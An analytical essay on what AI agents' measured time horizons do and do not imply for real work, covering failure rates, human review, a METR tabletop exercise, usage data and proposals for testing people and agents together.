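Nguyen and Fithian found that equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They recommend reading horizons alongside plots of how closely a task's length tracks its difficulty for AI.

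A horizon also applies only to the kind of work METR tested. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour software horizon would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of visual computer use. The ratio has probably changed, but the 27-hour figure is still no reason to expect an agent to manage three days of work in a booking system. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent speedup may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

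### Why shorter tasks are not automatically safe to hand over

An agent with a time horizon of X hours can't take over every task shorter than X. Kwa wrote his note to correct common misreadings, including the belief that it can. The agent's failure rate alone is too high for that. If a person gives an agent with a 27-hour horizon tasks spread evenly between zero and 27 hours, and its success curve has a slope of 1, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it will fail 31% of the tasks. The failed tasks will contain 39% of the work.

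Some work needs a much higher success rate than 50%. Kwa suggests at least 98% for certain tasks where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot. A 98% threshold makes sense when an unnoticed failure does 49 times as much harm as a success does good. This agent's 98% horizon is about 33 minutes under METR's formula. It would be about 11 minutes with a flatter curve, on which the 80% horizon is a sixth of the 50% horizon.

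Neither figure is reliable. METR fits its curve with only two parameters, so results on hard tasks affect the estimate for easy ones. Kwa calculates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones, to measure a 99% horizon directly. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no agent could pass more than 98%, so every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

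Ordinary work contains many more "broken" tasks than a benchmark does, which may help explain a dispute about time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with records of agents' work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimated, by converting scores from a general index of AI capabilities, that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. The companies' own data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He concludes that horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

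His 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. A measured 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, more than 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. OpenAI's October success rates for unaided work were 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, which also suggest a short horizon. A curve through the middle of those ranges crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes.

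Part of the gap comes from requiring an 80% success rate. Suppose an agent working without help fails 15% of real tasks, however short, because the request is impossible or depends on a fact only the person knows. To complete 80% of all tasks, it then has to complete 94% of the others. With a slope of 1, this cuts its 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would be without those impossible or underspecified tasks.

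A person could fix many of those failures with one sentence. In OpenAI's figures for unaided work, a run that needed one short correction counts the same as a run that produced nothing. Naam's comparison is therefore a good warning against leaving agents alone, but we can't learn much from it about how useful they are with a person's help. The trend in the figures is also hard to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed, so success may have risen partly because researchers learned which tasks to delegate.

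### Why a doubled horizon doesn't halve the work

Kwa also warns against assuming that twice the horizon means twice the automation. In the checkpoint calculation, where a person reviews a 16-hour task in eight segments, doubling the agent's half-life from 4 hours to 8 cuts review time only from 113 minutes to 95. The reduction is small because the agent was already getting most segments right and the person still has to look at all eight.

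The person could also double the length of the segments and review four instead of eight. This halves review time to 57 minutes if four hours of work takes no longer to review than two. If it takes twice as long, review time stays at 113 minutes. Interventions may likewise become rarer but longer, as Kwa expects.

The speedup that a time horizon implies depends on how people spend their time when an agent helps them. The table gives invented figures for the four activities Kwa lists, for a task that would take ten hours without AI.

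| Person's time | With the first agent | With an agent that has twice the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Waiting | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Checking output | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Writing code by hand | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Speedup | 2 times | 2.2 times |

Here the better agent halves the coding left to the person, but its output takes longer to check, so the speedup barely changes. With other figures, it could change a lot. Researchers would need real figures for many agents and task lengths, and Kwa thinks these would need to come from detailed sources such as screen recordings or code editor logs. Waiting time is especially hard to measure, as METR found in its second developer trial, because people do other work in the meantime.

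At the time of Kwa's note, none of METR's tasks involved an exchange with a person. Most projects that take people months do, so Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that the agent can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job without feedback. These are very different abilities, because a manager who spends an hour a week with an employee provides about 150 hours of direction over three years. Tasks that don't include a manager can't show which ability the agent has.

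### A game with imaginary agents

METR ran a two-hour tabletop exercise to imagine what much longer horizons would do for its own staff. One manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities from February 2026, but pretended to have agents with a horizon of about 200 hours. Everyone outside METR still had the technology of the time, with horizons of about 12 hours. Kwa ran the game. Every 15 minutes covered half a day, and the players got through two simulated days.

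Most people guessed that they had worked 3 to 5 times as fast as they would have with February's AI. The imaginary horizon was about 17 times the real one. If speed grows as a power of the horizon, the low guess gives

speedup = (new horizon / old horizon)^0.39

since 17 to the power 0.39 is about 3. On this rule, each doubling of the horizon makes people only 1.3 times as fast. To make them twice as fast, the horizon would have to grow almost sixfold, which would take about nine months at the current pace.

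The exponent has very little evidence behind it. Nobody did the work, so the speedups are guesses rather than measurements. Kwa decided how well the agents performed on tasks that were hard to verify, and he warns that optimism may have skewed the guesses. Even developers who had done the work misjudged their speed in METR's first trial, where they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. One pair of horizons also can't show that the relationship is a power law. The high guess of a 5-times speedup would put the exponent at 0.57. If the true speedup were only 1.5 times, the exponent would be 0.14, and doubling the time horizon would make people just 10% faster.

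METR's pilot comparing two models on one optimization task offers a weak check. People with Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. With an exponent of 0.39, that speedup would require Fable 5 to have a horizon 4.5 times that of Opus 4.6, or about 54 hours, which is twice METR's highest figure for any public model. The exponent may be too low, or optimizing a script may benefit more than most work because progress is easy to measure. The uncertainty in both horizons is also large enough to explain the mismatch.

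The game was more useful for showing how people might spend their time. Agents could carry out ideas almost as soon as players thought of them, so players spent their time choosing priorities and reading results. On the second day, the researcher Nate Rush was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Agents could do about 200 hours of human work overnight, but only if someone had prepared a suitable task, such as improving a well-defined score.

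Kwa then sketched a future project that would take 42 days but include only about 8 hours of work by agents, apart from running the tests. An AI company would need 14 days to review the findings, METR would wait 10 days for access to an unreleased model, and internal review would take at least another 5. Agents that worked twice as fast would shorten the project by only about four hours. Tom Cunningham, another player, suggested that agents could reduce these delays by predicting reviewers' comments or survey results, so that people sent out only drafts worth a reviewer's time. He also thought that less experienced staff would struggle to contribute, since most of the remaining work was setting goals and judging output.

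### What people add in ordinary conversations

Real use is better evidence than a game, but it raises a different problem. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index found that Claude succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours in business use and 19 hours in chat, compared with about 2 hours in METR's tests.

Users' corrections or their choice of tasks could each explain the 19-hour figure on their own. On a curve with a slope of 1, a model with a 2-hour horizon completes 9.5% of 19-hour tasks without help. Users could raise this to 50% if their corrections rescued 45% of the tasks that would have failed. Even without corrections, the success rate could reach 50% if users were 9.5 times as likely to bring a task the model could do as one it couldn't.

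The truth is probably a mixture of users choosing tasks the model can do and users correcting its work. If users were three times as likely to bring a task that would work, the model would complete 24% of their 19-hour tasks without help, and users would have to correct the model to success on about a third of the rest. The human contribution would still be substantial, but the Economic Index can't distinguish this mixture from many others.

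The business figure offers a little evidence that human correction lengthens the time horizon. A program that sends requests to a model usually allows less back-and-forth than a chat, so correction would produce a gap like the one between 3.5 hours for businesses and 19 hours for chat. However, businesses also select tasks, perhaps differently from chat users. A company will build a tool only around a job it has already seen the model do, while a chat user can abandon a bad start and ask for something easier. Claude, which graded the results, may also judge a long, friendly conversation more generously than a single reply.

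Anthropic could separate the two effects by rerunning a random sample of chat tasks with only the user's opening message. The difference between the reruns and METR's results for tasks of the same length would mostly reflect which tasks people bring, while the difference between the reruns and the original conversations would mostly reflect what people add along the way. This method would somewhat exaggerate the value of correction, because people who expect a conversation often start with a vague request and fill in the details later. Asking some users to write a complete brief at the start would reduce this problem.

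### What a score means for a particular task

Multiplying an agent's success rate by the length of a task gives an estimate of the hours saved, but the estimate is wrong in predictable ways. If an agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks, for example, this method gives an average saving of five hours per task. Whether that is too high or too low depends on whether the task is shorter or longer than the agent's time horizon and on how easily a person can check the result.

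The table applies this to an agent with a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 1. For the 4-hour task, the person reviews one attempt and does the work by hand if it fails. For the 80-hour task, the person divides the work into eight 10-hour parts and has the agent redo any that are bad. The person is assumed to catch every error, and the figures leave out the time needed to write instructions.

| Task | Saving the score suggests | Saving with a person reviewing | How to read the score |
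|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, takes 5 minutes to check | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | About right. The agent usually succeeds and failures are cheap to find. |
| 4 hours, takes 2 hours to check | 3.5 hours | 1.5 hours | Overstates assisted value. The person has to review the good work as well as the bad. |
| 80 hours, each part takes 15 minutes to check | 20 hours | 77 hours | Greatly understates it. Most full runs fail, but the person can quickly find and replace the bad parts. |
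| 80 hours, each part takes 5 hours to check | 20 hours | 25 hours | Could go either way. At 7 hours per part, the saving falls to about 3 hours. |

The complementarity argument is therefore strongest for long tasks that people can divide and check quickly, such as writing a program that has to pass many separate tests. But if software can do the checking and send back the failures, much of the 77-hour saving no longer depends on a person.

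Human judgment should matter most on long tasks that are hard to check, but a time horizon is least informative for those tasks. METR's 27-hour horizon comes from tasks with checkable answers. An agent may be much worse at planning a hospital's staffing than at a programming job of the same length, so nobody can be sure whether the staffing task is above or below the agent's horizon. The review times are also guesses, and people who can't tell good work from bad will miss errors that are counted as caught in the table.

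A person's knowledge of the project can completely change how a row applies to them. Experienced developers like those in METR's first trial may not find even a short, checkable task worth delegating, while a newcomer to the same project might save hours by delegating it. Before relying on any row, a person could time a few of their own tasks with and without an agent, counting time spent on failed attempts.

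### Testing people and agents together

Because so much depends on the person, several researchers, including Kulveit and colleagues as well as Haupt and Brynjolfsson, want to include people in the tests. METR's pilot on a fixed task shows one practical design. By adding a group of people without AI and some runs by the agent alone, METR could compare both with people using AI on the same task.

Researchers could also vary how much help a person gives, such as none, 10 minutes or 2 hours, and report a separate horizon for each. Suppose two agents both have a horizon of 27 hours when working alone, but 10 minutes of help raises one to 60 hours and leaves the other unchanged. The two would score the same in an autonomous evaluation, but a supervisor would much prefer the one that improves with help.

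Such tests would be expensive. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first trial, one person's attempt at a 27-hour task would cost about $4,000. Ten people on each of 20 such tasks would cost $810,000 for the group without AI alone. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the models in the test may be out of date before anyone has analyzed the results.

People's speeds also vary so much that small tests can't measure a speedup precisely. Suppose their times on a task typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.3, as in ErnestScribbler's analysis. With ten people in each group doing one task each, a measured speedup of 1.8 times would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.7. Narrowing the interval to within 20% of the measured speedup would take about 160 people per group. Giving everyone several tasks or comparing each person with themselves would reduce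 that number, but each participant would have to spend longer in the study.

Companies already have data from their own staff that is easier to collect. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, but running time doesn't show how much of the work was useful. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This estimate comes closer to measuring people and AI working as a team, but it partly depends on Claude's own ratings and doesn't include how much supervision the work needed.

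OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. For the remaining 60% to do the full team's work, each person would have to be about 1.7 times as productive. The question is easy to ask, and the answer covers the time spent directing agents, checking their work and waiting for them. But the trade was hypothetical, and people misjudge their own speed.

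A team's score may improve for reasons unrelated to the model. People learn to use agents, so a team tested in December may beat one tested in June even with the same software. Random assignment solves this when researchers compare models at the same time, but not when they want a trend over several years, which is what made time horizons useful. Retesting an old model with each new group would help, but it would take even more human hours.

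Another objection is that team scores are the wrong measure for some purposes. A company that wants to know whether an agent could do serious damage without help has to test the agent alone, because a helpful partner would hide the difference between an agent that needs constant correction and one that needs none.

Fixed tasks also leave out much of the direction a person provides. In METR's pilot, everyone had to speed up the same script, so nobody could gain by noticing that a different project mattered more. Researchers could let participants choose among several projects and ask independent experts to value the results. But the experts would need time to judge the work and would often disagree. A team might also do well just because it picked an easy project that the experts liked.
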